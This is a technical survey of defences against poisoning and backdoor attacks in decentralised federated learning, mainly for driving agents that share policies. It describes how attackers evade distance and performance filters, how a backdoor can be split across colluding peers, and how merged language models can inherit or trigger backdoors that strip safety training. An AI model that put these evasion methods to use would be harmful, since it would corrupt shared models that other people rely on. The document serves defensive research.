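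Their theorem on distance shows that if a participant can choose a reference point, a distance measure and a threshold that separate harmless from harmful updates without error, it can also win the model-building game for every ε. It could try out updates near the reference point, keep those it recognises as good and build an excellent model from them, so it would have nothing to learn from anyone else.

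The theorem applies only to perfect filters, so it does not rule out a filter that stops 99% of harmful updates. The proof also doesn't account for how long the search would take, and finding a good solution can be far harder than recognising one, as with a sudoku.

Raynal and Troncoso describe how an attacker can exploit an imperfect filter through repetition. Even if every message stays within the threshold δ, the attacker can move the model by up to δ in each round. The Normalized attack and small shifts within the honest spread work similarly. A smaller threshold slows the attacker but also slows honest learning.

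They tested this on handwritten digits with 20 users, two of whom were compromised and tried to drive everyone's parameters to zero. The defences were the clipping rule behind ClippedGossip, a version of Krum that averages several well-placed updates, and RoFL, which limits the length of each update. When the users had very different data, they failed to learn under all three rules, and their models still moved towards the attackers' target. When the data were alike, the users did learn, but their models still drifted towards the target, though more slowly.

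A smaller clipping radius slowed both the attack and honest users' learning. With a radius of 0.5, the attack made little progress in 50 rounds, but users learned nothing even without an attacker. With a radius of 5, users learned quickly when everyone was honest, but any attackers present had almost complete control by the end. Setting the radius from the spread of the neighbours' updates made matters worse, because attackers could nearly triple the radius by increasing that spread. CS+ limits this manipulation because its radius cannot exceed the longest honest difference.

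Average scores could also hide the damage. In a test on diabetes data with two attackers among ten users, the error rate settled at 32%, the same as the best result in the earlier study that supplied the task. But the attacked models diagnosed nobody with diabetes, and were right 68% of the time only because most people in the test data did not have it. In a driving task with one attacker among 11 vehicles, the models trained with two of the three rules always predicted a steering angle of zero. The steering error was about twice that of the original study, but training was also a tenth as long, which may explain part of the difference.

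These results show that three particular rules can fail badly. They do not show that every distance-based rule must fail to the same degree.

### What a behaviour test can judge

A participant that tests received models on its own data avoids the problem with distance, but its tests may miss how a model behaves on other data. Raynal and Troncoso's second theorem is that a participant's ability to judge updates is proportional to its ability to learn the task alone. A participant whose data represent the whole task well can judge updates accurately, but it needs little help. When its data leave out part of the task, it could learn that part from others, but it cannot tell which updates to that part are good.

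To test this, they gave one of ten users increasing amounts of digit data and compared its judgements with results on the complete dataset. The user applied either RD-SVM, which rejects models that perform worse than its own, or ERR, which rejects the updates that raise the error most. With 10% of the training data, an equal share among ten users, it accepted 31.5% of the harmful updates under RD-SVM and 36.9% under ERR. When it had data on only two of the ten digits, half of the updates it accepted were harmful. Its judgement improved sharply once it had data on eight.

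All the users in this experiment were honest. An update counted as harmful if it made the model perform worse on the full data, even slightly, so many of the mistakes may have done little damage. Raynal and Troncoso expect a real attacker to do better, since it can design updates to escape detection. That seems likely for harm confined to digits the user has never seen, but an update that ruined performance on familiar digits would be easy to catch.

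The proof also doesn't fully support the claim that judging and learning are proportional. It uses data that represent the task well enough to evaluate every possible model at once. Judging one model takes much less data. A thousand labelled examples are enough to measure an error rate of 10% to within about two percentage points, however large the model is, as long as the attacker hasn't seen those examples. Training a good model may require many more. A participant can therefore judge average performance well while it still has a lot to learn, provided that its examples come from the whole task.

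An attacker can still send a model that scores well on the honest agents' incomplete data and badly elsewhere. El-Mhamdi and colleagues had earlier raised this objection to MOZI, which combines a distance filter with a performance test. Raynal and Troncoso did not test such combined defences, but they doubt that adding one kind of filter fixes the faults of the other.

### Agents that can gather fresh experience

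Raynal and Troncoso assume that each participant has a fixed set of data. A reinforcement-learning agent can run a received policy in a simulator and collect new data. It then observes the states the policy leads to, which its old records may not contain, and can measure the return without relying on its critic. This considerably weakens the conflict between robustness and learning for average return. If the return has a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, for example, averaging 25 runs gives a standard error of 0.02. Learning the policy from scratch would usually take far longer.

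Ruling out rare failures takes many more runs. An agent needs about 300 runs without a crash before it can be 95% confident that a policy crashes in fewer than 1% of runs. In "Merge", a vehicle's entire training took at most 260 runs. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives 99.95% of scenarios without a collision as the minimum for putting a driving policy on the road. Confirming that rate with the same confidence takes about 6,000 scenarios without a collision.

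An agent that frequently mixes policies cannot run such a test every time. In one simulation of "Merge", the 13 vehicles assembled 30,486 reference policies, or about 2,300 each. At 6,000 scenarios per policy, each vehicle would need about 14 million test runs. Testing the agent's own mixed policy at longer intervals takes fewer runs, but several harmful segments may enter the policy between tests.

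Fresh experience also covers only the situations that the agent can produce. A car that has never driven on snow, and whose simulator doesn't include it, cannot test how a policy drives on snow, yet it could learn most from a neighbour with winter experience. The conflict that Raynal and Troncoso describe applies in full here. It also applies to backdoors, because the agent cannot identify which trigger to test.

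### Hidden behaviours in shared driving and game policies

Zhang and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on hidden behaviours in federated reinforcement learning. They simulated ten driving agents, two of them compromised, on a copy of a Baltimore highway that they built from drone recordings. A central server combined the agents' updates using one of twelve rules, including their own, SecApp, which keeps only updates that are close to most of the others and not too far from the previous round's result.

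The experiments used three attacks from earlier research on single agents and teams. BACKDOORL hides a second policy that activates under certain conditions, BadRL poisons only a few critical parts of the model, and MARNet coordinates several compromised agents. Each cell of the table gives the share of scenarios without a collision, followed by the attack's success rate.

| Rule | BACKDOORL | BadRL | MARNet |
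|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 23.7% / 89.5% | 27.4% / 81.7% | 13.5% / 90.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 15.7% / 56.2% | 100% / 8.5% | 100% / 9.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 100% / 5.6% | 100% / 9.9% | 100% / 6.2% |
| Krum | 28.5% / 77.8% | 100% / 3.1% | 21.6% / 63.0% |
| FedPG-BR | 100% / 7.1% | 100% / 8.8% | 100% / 5.3% |
| SecApp | 100% / 3.5% | 100% / 3.1% | 100% / 2.9% |

Six of the twelve rules failed against at least one of the three attacks. The median withstood all three, but it did poorly against four other attacks that aimed to make the agents drive badly in general, leaving only 7% to 14% of scenarios without a collision.

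Oddly, the collision-free rate also collapsed wherever an attack succeeded. A backdoor should leave ordinary driving intact, so either these attacks were much cruder than a real backdoor or the scenarios included the trigger. If ordinary driving did suffer this much, a simple road test would have exposed every successful attack in the table. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about behaviour that stays hidden until its trigger appears. The remaining success rates of 3% to 10% are also hard to interpret without knowing how often a clean policy makes the same mistakes.

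Gao and colleagues studied an attack on decentralised agents in which each compromised peer's policy contains only part of the harmful behaviour, so each looks less suspicious than a policy containing all of it. When honest agents average the policies, the parts combine. In the games Breakout and Seaquest, honest agents scored much lower when a trigger was present than when it was absent. An older attack that puts the whole behaviour into one policy did similar damage.

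Gao and colleagues also prove that the combined policy stays within 2LB of the one the attackers want, where L limits how sharply the policy reacts to a change of state and B limits the size of the triggered states. Two sets of action probabilities can differ by at most 2 on this scale, so the bound is informative only if LB is less than one. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, but both use plain averaging to combine policies. A coordinate-wise median might stop a behaviour that attackers have divided in this way, because only one peer supports each part. Selective mixing might not, since an agent can accept the parts one after another if none of them lowers its reward. Both possibilities still need testing.

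Some hidden behaviours may not reduce reward. *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) describes backdoors that make a model reveal information about other participants. An agent that judges policies only by reward has no basis for rejecting a policy with such a backdoor.

### Harm in a few layers

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, found that a backdoor often depends on a small subset of a network's layers. Attackers who made up 10% of the participants got past seven defences by changing only those layers.

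Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026) refined this attack in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* and made the harmful updates resemble honest ones. They simulated 100 users, ten of them malicious, and selected ten users at random in each round. In their best runs on colour images with a standard 18-layer network, the classifier gave the attackers' chosen answer on 95.6% of triggered images under the trimmed mean and 93.3% under the median. Plain averaging was only slightly worse, at 96.7%. Accuracy on ordinary images was 78.1% with the trimmed mean and 79.6% with the median, slightly higher than without an attack.

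The attackers almost never had a majority. Each round draws ten users from 100, and five or more of them are malicious less than 0.1% of the time. About a third of rounds include no malicious users. Defences that worked against an older backdoor did not necessarily work against this one. A version of Krum that averages several updates limited the older attack to 4% of triggered images but let the new one succeed on 92%. On a much smaller network for pictures of clothing, the same rule limited the new attack to 75%.

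These results weaken the case for filtering a policy layer by layer, because Foroughi and colleagues' attack does not depend on a conspicuous deviation. The median and the trimmed mean already check each parameter separately, and both failed. It is unknown whether driving policies concentrate harmful behaviour in the same way, and because their networks are much smaller, they may behave differently from image classifiers.

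### Harm that appears only after merging

Developers often combine several versions of a language model by averaging or adding their parameters, which is close to what gossiping agents do with policies. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) reports that a merged model can inherit a backdoor from one of its source models, even when the others are clean.

Testing each model before merging may not catch harmful policies. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) presents an attack in which models that look safe separately lose their safety training when merged. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), only one model needs to be malicious. Its backdoor stays dormant until someone merges the model with others derived from the same base, including models the attacker has never seen. The paper recommends safety audits before and after merging.

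The same could happen to a driving policy. RSM tests the reference policy, but the agent then drives with an untested mixture of that policy and its own. Gossiping agents often start from identical parameters, so they also meet the condition of a common base. However, developers usually merge language models once and in large proportions, whereas agents using RSM mix policies in many small steps, so a dormant behaviour might emerge gradually or not at all.

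Research on language models that learn together is at an early stage. *FedGraph* (2026) proposes a defence for language models that participants fine-tune jointly through a server, and describes the effect of backdoors in that setting as underexplored. No published test seems to cover language agents that exchange weights or adapters (small add-on sets of weights) directly with each other.

### Rejecting the honest specialist

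A filter strict enough to stop unusual harmful policies also rejects unusual useful ones. The advantage test, which accepts the policy that crashes on ice, can reject a policy from which the agent could have learned to avoid the crash. Suppose a neighbour has learned to drive on ice. Its policy gains 100 in the one state out of a thousand that is icy, but loses 0.2 in all the others because it is too cautious on dry roads. Its average advantage is −0.0998, so an exact test rejects it. With 50 samples, the agent sees no icy state 95% of the time and rejects the policy then too.

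Robust aggregation rules can reject specialists as outliers, as they did in the two-group experiment of He and colleagues. Foroughi and colleagues measured how often this happens to honest users under FLAME, a defence that clusters updates and removes the outliers. FLAME blocked most of an older backdoor attack, accepting 5.6% of the malicious updates, but it accepted only 74.9% of the honest ones. Against their own attack, it accepted 89.5% of the malicious updates and 58.6% of the honest ones, so an honest user with unusual data was more likely to be rejected than an attacker who imitated the majority.

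Zhang and colleagues show that, in driving, an overly strict filter can make cooperation worse than learning alone. SecApp accepts an update only if more than half of all updates lie within a distance ψ of it. With ψ = 1, the trained policy avoided collisions in every scenario. With ψ = 0.1, it did so in only 82.1%, although no agent was compromised, because the filter excluded too many honest updates. An agent that learned alone avoided collisions in 89.5%.

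Looser thresholds let more harmful policies through. At ψ = 5, one of the eight attacks reduced the collision-free rate to 34.6%, and at ψ = 10, three attacks reduced it to below 50%. Of the four values Zhang and colleagues tried, only ψ = 1 worked both with and without attackers. They set ψ to 5 for a second task, in which agents decide what data to store at mobile-phone masts, so an operator can't simply copy a threshold from one task to another.

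Some of the cost is unavoidable. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved a limit for any method that must cope with delayed messages. Let h be the number of honest agents, f the number of compromised ones and K the largest difference between two honest agents' gradients at the same parameters. In the worst case, no method can guarantee to bring the honest agents' average gradient below about

(2f/h) × K

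With eight honest agents and two compromised ones, this limit is half of K. It falls to zero if all honest agents learn from the same kind of experience, because K is then zero. It is highest in a team of specialists, where agents have the most to teach one another and an attacker can most easily pass for one of them.

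## Putting a combined defence together and testing it

Because distance-based and behaviour-based filters miss different kinds of harm, several existing defences use both in stages. Other defences have each agent judge its neighbours against its own model. So far, researchers have tested these defences on classifiers, not on agents that exchange policy segments.

### UBAR and BALANCE

*Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* introduced UBAR, which filters by distance and then by performance. Each agent estimates what share of its neighbours is honest and keeps that share, choosing those whose parameters are closest to its own. It then runs the remaining models on a batch of its own training data and averages those that do at least as well as its own model. The distance check comes first because it takes little computation and leaves fewer models to run.

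Suppose an agent using UBAR has ten neighbours and assumes that four are honest. Its own error score is 0.50, and the four closest models score 0.40, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70, so it averages the two that score below 0.50. If all four had errors above 0.50, UBAR would still use the best of them, with a weight of one half in the published tests, while RSM would leave the policy unchanged. Under UBAR, an agent that is ahead of its neighbours therefore always mixes in a worse model, and a compromised peer only needs the lowest error of the four to be that model.

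In tests with 30 honest image classifiers and up to 30 compromised ones, the honest classifiers learned normally with UBAR under random noise, reversed signs and an attack that keeps its parameters close to the honest ones. The median, Krum, Bulyan and BRIDGE all failed against the last two when half the agents were compromised. Combining the models took 0.55 seconds per step with UBAR and 0.05 with plain averaging. All agents had similar data, which makes a performance test more reliable.

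BALANCE uses only distance, but it measures distance from the agent's own parameters and tightens the threshold over time. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, have agent i accept the parameters of neighbour j in round t of T if

‖θⱼ − θᵢ‖ ≤ c · e^(−kt/T) · ‖θᵢ‖

With their settings of c = 0.3 and k = 1, an agent whose parameter vector has length 10 accepts models within a distance of 3 at the start and 1.1 at the end. It moves halfway towards the average of the models it accepts, and it doesn't need to know how many neighbours are compromised.

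Fang and colleagues tested the rule on handwritten digits with 20 agents, four of them compromised and each linked to ten others. The table gives the error rate of the worst honest agent, averaged over ten runs. An agent that learned alone had an error rate of up to 29%.

| Rule | No attack | Attack on the trimmed mean | Poisoned training inputs | Dissensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10% | 91% | 90% | 91% |
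| Trimmed mean | 11% | 81% | 49% | 86% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 14% | 63% | 45% | 87% |
| UBAR | 14% | 14% | 90% | 23% |
| BALANCE | 10% | 11% | 11% | 10% |

Under all three attacks, agents that used the trimmed mean or the median would have done better to disconnect. UBAR also had trouble with uneven data. When each agent had only three of the ten digits, UBAR's worst error rate was 42% without any attack, compared with 10% for BALANCE. UBAR probably struggled because useful models did badly on the receiver's few digits.

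The experiments support BALANCE better than its theorem does. For neural networks, the theorem limits the average squared length of the gradient, and one term of that limit is

4cGP(1 − a)/η

where G is the greatest possible length of the gradient, P that of the parameters, a the agent's weight on its own model and η the learning rate. In the digit tests, c = 0.3, a = 0.5 and η = 0.0003, so the term equals 2,000GP. But the squared gradient can never exceed G² anyway. The theorem therefore says something new only if G is more than 2,000 times P.

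Like other distance-based filters, BALANCE is vulnerable to repeated small shifts. If the agent in the example accepts only compromised neighbours at the edge of its threshold, it moves by 1.5 in the first round and then measures distance from its new position. Gabrielli and Tolomei also got backdoors through by placing the attackers carefully.

### Later versions and their failures

*Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* describes DFL-C, a method in which all agents agree on one set of updates before combining them, so a peer cannot give different versions to different neighbours. DFL-C weights each update by a trust score based on how close the update is to the others and how steady the sender has been.

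DFL-C reached 68% accuracy in a test where ten agents learned to classify pictures of clothing from very uneven data and some of them trained on false labels. BALANCE averaged 55%, and its worst agent reached 35%. DFL-C was also six points ahead without an attack, so part of its lead comes from giving every agent more data to learn from. Reaching agreement took seconds to tens of seconds for larger models, and the tests included at most 13 agents.

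In *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries*, Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 mobile devices that learned to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. Compromised devices sent random noise and false information about their contacts. Devices that learned alone were about 92% accurate. With BALANCE, accuracy fell to 54% when 40 devices were compromised and to 15% when 60 were. On a second dataset, BALANCE never exceeded 17% accuracy, while UBAR did well with few attackers but failed once half the devices were compromised.

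The result for BALANCE is strange. *Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025) points out that random noise is the easiest attack for a distance filter to reject. Even an agent that rejects every peer should do as well as one that learns alone. The published formula doesn't define what happens when an agent accepts nobody, so the way the test handled that case may explain the collapse. Another group should repeat the experiment.

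Vaishnav and colleagues' own method, DMTT, checks the length of a neighbour's parameters, its model's performance on the receiver's data and its reports about the network. If too few neighbours pass, the receiver relies mostly on its own model. They report that DMTT always does better than learning alone. In their figures for the first dataset, however, it scored 88% to 91% with 40 to 60 devices compromised, slightly below learning alone.

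Other recent results are closer. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), a rule that weights senders by reputation reached 72.6% on colour images with a fifth of the agents compromised, and BALANCE reached 71.4%. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) combines more filters, screening updates by performance, direction and length before applying a robust rule to each coordinate.

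### A proposal for policy segments

The proposed procedure below combines known parts, but nobody has tested it as a whole. Here f is the largest number of compromised neighbours an agent must allow for.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authenticate every sender, with one key per agent | Forged copies, altered messages and one peer posing as several | Managing keys and giving up anonymity |
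| 2. Collect 2f + 1 copies of each segment from different agents | A compromised majority among the copies | Traffic that grows with f |
| 3. Take the median of each parameter | Extreme values | Losing what only one or two agents have learned |
| 4. Test the assembled policy in fresh and deliberately rare situations | Segments that don't fit together and harm in situations the tester can create | Simulator time |
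| 5. Take a limited step and test the result | Small harmful shifts and mixtures that are worse than either policy | Slower learning |
| 6. Save a checkpoint and a record of senders | Harm that comes to light later | A little storage |

Authentication shows who sent a segment, but not whether its content is safe. It is more useful when combined with commitments, which are short fingerprints that fix a file's content without revealing it. SketchGuard, by Rangwala and colleagues, uses commitments and saves traffic by comparing short summaries of models before downloading any of them in full. Agents commit to their models before they learn how the summaries will be calculated, so an attacker can't design a harmful model with a harmless summary. The receiver checks every downloaded model again and bans a sender whose model doesn't match its summary. SketchGuard matched the error rates of the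 filters it was built around to within 0.3 percentage points and used 30% less traffic under attack.

In the segment procedure, a commitment would stop a peer from choosing its parameters after seeing who requests which segment. The peer could still commit to different versions for different neighbours, so agents should forward the commitments they receive. Two conflicting commitments signed by the same peer for the same round prove misconduct. For 12 agents and four segments, forwarding the commitments takes less than 25 kilobytes per agent per round.

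This step conflicts with privacy. Feng and colleagues remove the sender labels that an agent needs to count one copy per peer. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) finds an approximate median without revealing anyone's values, by repeatedly counting how many values lie below a given number. The method tolerates just under a quarter of the agents being compromised. But an agent that never sees the separate copies cannot later trace a harmful one to its sender.

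The median comes before the behaviour test because it takes little compute and leaves only one policy to test. The published selective method tests three reference policies per round, so testing only one allows three times as many runs of that policy in the same simulator time. The agents should start from the same parameters so that their hidden units match.

The operator tests rare situations by starting the simulator in them. Suppose a policy crashes half the time on ice, and ice appears in one run in a thousand. Five runs that start on ice have only a 3% chance of missing the fault. It would take about 7,000 ordinary runs to do as well. The operator should keep some of the test situations secret and change them from time to time, because an attacker can train a policy to pass a known test. These tests will still miss any trigger that nobody thought to include.

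As well as the step limit, the defence needs a cap on the total change since the last thorough test. At the strict limit calculated for RSM, one step changes the probability of an action by at most about 0.4 percentage points. If the operator allows a total change of ten points, the agent can take 25 such steps before it must pass the full set of tests again. The cap stops a patient attacker from moving the policy far between tests, without requiring the full set every round.

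### Twelve agents, two of them compromised

Suppose 12 agents can all reach one another and two are compromised. With f = 2, an agent needs five copies of each segment, at least three of which are honest. Downloading all five takes five policies' worth of traffic per round, compared with three for Yu and colleagues, who use three reference policies. For their driving policy, that is 1.4 megabytes instead of 0.8. An agent that counts its own segment as one of the five downloads only 1.1 megabytes.

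An honest majority guarantees only that the median lies within the honest range. Suppose the honest values of a parameter follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and both compromised peers always send very high values. An agent combines its own copy with those of four randomly chosen neighbours:

| Compromised copies among the five | Probability | Average shift of the median |
|---|---|---|
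| 0 | 38% | 0 |
| 1 | 51% | 0.30σ |
| 2 | 11% | 0.85σ |

Overall, the average shift is 0.24σ, compared with 0.25σ if the agent instead collects copies from all 11 neighbours. Collecting from all of them takes almost three times the traffic and avoids the worst rounds, but it doesn't reduce the steady push in one direction. The step limit and the behaviour tests have to handle that push.

The calculation also assumes that f is correct. If a third agent is compromised, all three are among the four neighbours chosen for a segment 2.4% of the time, and they then control that segment's median. With separate draws for four segments, this happens to at least one segment in 9% of rounds. An operator who suspects three compromised agents should use seven copies.

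### The missing experiment

No published experiment compares selective mixing and robust aggregation on the same reinforcement-learning task under attack. A suitable test would use 12 learning vehicles in the "Merge" simulation, with a penalty for collisions added to the reward. It would compare six methods: no sharing, plain averaging, selective mixing, the trimmed mean, the median and the combined procedure. Each method that shares parameters would face four kinds of compromised peer, as well as a run without any:

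- A random peer sends large noise. Any useful filter should stop it, so this mainly checks that the software works.
- An adaptive peer knows the defence, its settings and every honest policy. It searches for the parameters that do the most harm and still get through, and it may send different versions to different neighbours.
- A rare-trigger peer sends a policy that drives normally until a particular situation occurs. One trigger should be among the test situations and another should not, to separate what the tests catch from what they miss.
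- A wrong-objective peer has a reward for speed but no penalty for collisions. It otherwise follows the protocol honestly.

Each defence needs its own adaptive attack. Fang and colleagues note that their strongest attack on BALANCE may do less damage to other rules, because they built it for BALANCE. The attacker should also get two versions of the task, one in which it knows the secret test situations and one in which it doesn't.

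Compromised vehicles should at first drive normally and do harm only through their messages. Otherwise, bad driving by the attackers would lower everyone's reward and hide the effect of the filters. A later series of tests can add harmful driving.

A dense network and a sparse one would cover the main difference in connectivity. The dense network links all 12 agents to each other, and the sparse one is a ring that links each agent to the three nearest on either side. With two compromised agents, the dense network satisfies the CS+ condition, but the ring is beyond the limit for all methods wherever those agents are placed. The adaptive attacker should try several positions on the ring.

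Each method needs many repeat runs because results can vary widely between seeds. Vaishnav and colleagues used three random seeds, and in one setting UBAR's average accuracy was 39.5% with a standard deviation of 35 points, so the average gives very little information. Suppose the return has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, and a difference of 0.05 between two methods would matter. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 16 runs of each method. With 20 seeds, the five sharing methods need 5 × 5 × 2 × 20 = 1,000 runs, and learning alone needs another 20.

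For every run, the experimenters should record:

- the average return and the return of the worst honest agent, from a reward signal that no peer can alter
- the collision rate
- how often honest agents show the harmful behaviour when the trigger appears, compared with agents that never met an attacker
- how far honest policies move compared with clean runs
- the share of honest segments that each filter rejects or overrides
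- traffic and computing time.

The comparison should also include a skill that only one honest agent has learned, such as driving on ice, and measure how far it spreads. Otherwise, a defence that blocks every attack by stopping agents from learning anything useful from each other would look perfect. Even the worst-performing agent should do at least as well as it would by learning on its own. If it doesn't, the method is worse than switching off communication.

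Further runs should remove the median, the behaviour test and the step limit from the combined procedure one at a time. If the result barely changes without one of them, that step isn't worth including. Selective mixing should also be tested with four reference policies per round, to match the traffic of the combined procedure. Otherwise, a gain from extra data could be mistaken for a gain from better filtering.

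### Warning signs during operation

An operator rarely knows the trigger or the attacker's aim, but several signs justify a closer look:

- A sender signs two different commitments for the same round.
- One sender's segments appear unusually often in policies that fail the test.
- A sender's values lie on the same side of the median round after round.
- The gains that the advantage test predicted add up to far more than the actual increase in return.
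- The agents agree closely while their return falls, or they split into two groups.
- A policy starts to fail rare situations that it used to handle.

Only conflicting commitments prove misconduct. An honest agent that drives on unusual roads may also stay on one side of the median for a long time. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an agent that checks 11 neighbours per round will raise about 11 false alarms in 100 rounds. Most alarms should therefore lead to further tests rather than a ban.

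Trust scores fall slowly when a peer behaves well at first and then turns harmful. In DFL-C, each new score is 80% of the old score plus 20% of the latest result. Such a peer therefore keeps at least 80% of its score after one bad round and 33% after five, even if its harmful updates earn nothing. Giving the latest result more weight would lower the score faster, but it would also penalise honest agents more for a single bad batch of data.

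Attackers can also abuse the process for reporting compromised peers. *PoCQ* (2026) describes bad-mouthing, in which dishonest participants attack the process that judges others instead of attacking the model. If up to two agents may be compromised, an accusation without proof should require at least three accusers, so that at least one is honest. Wrongful bans also weaken the defence. If the team of 12 expels two honest agents, the remaining ten include two compromised agents, which is too many for the CS+ guarantee.

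### After a detection

All agents should stop accepting parameters from the suspect at the same time, because any that continue can pass its influence on to the others. While the operator investigates, it is safer to stop all mixing and let agents drive with their last fully tested policies. A vehicle that may behave dangerously must also stop driving.

The agents then return to a checkpoint from before the harm began, which may be much earlier than the alarm. Once the operator can reproduce the harmful behaviour, it can test old checkpoints to find when the behaviour first appeared. If the behaviour persists once acquired, the operator can halve the range with each test and search 1,000 checkpoints in about ten tests. For the driving policy, 1,000 checkpoints take up less than 300 megabytes per agent. The operator should save the critic and the recorded experience with each policy so that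 it can restore them too, because false rewards may have corrupted the current versions.

Ordinary training from the current policy is a poor substitute for restoring an earlier one, because an agent can't learn to respond differently to the trigger if it never encounters it. After the restoration, agents can retrain on their own trusted data and resume mixing with peers that have passed the tests. They should add the newly discovered situation to the tests and rerun them at each stage.

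Agents that never received anything directly from the suspect also need checking. *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* calculates how much an attacker must exaggerate its message to influence a distant agent under plain averaging. If every agent has four neighbours, the attacker must shift its message by 5³ = 125 times the amount it wants to shift an agent three links away. A filter would easily detect a shift that large, but it might miss repeated small ones.

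The record of senders shows which agents the harm could have reached and when, so in a large network the operator can start with those most exposed to the suspect. It saves little work in the team of 12, because every agent may have mixed in the suspect's parameters after one round in the dense network or two on the ring. All 12 should go back to a clean checkpoint before any mixing resumes, because a single agent that keeps the harmful policy can spread it again.
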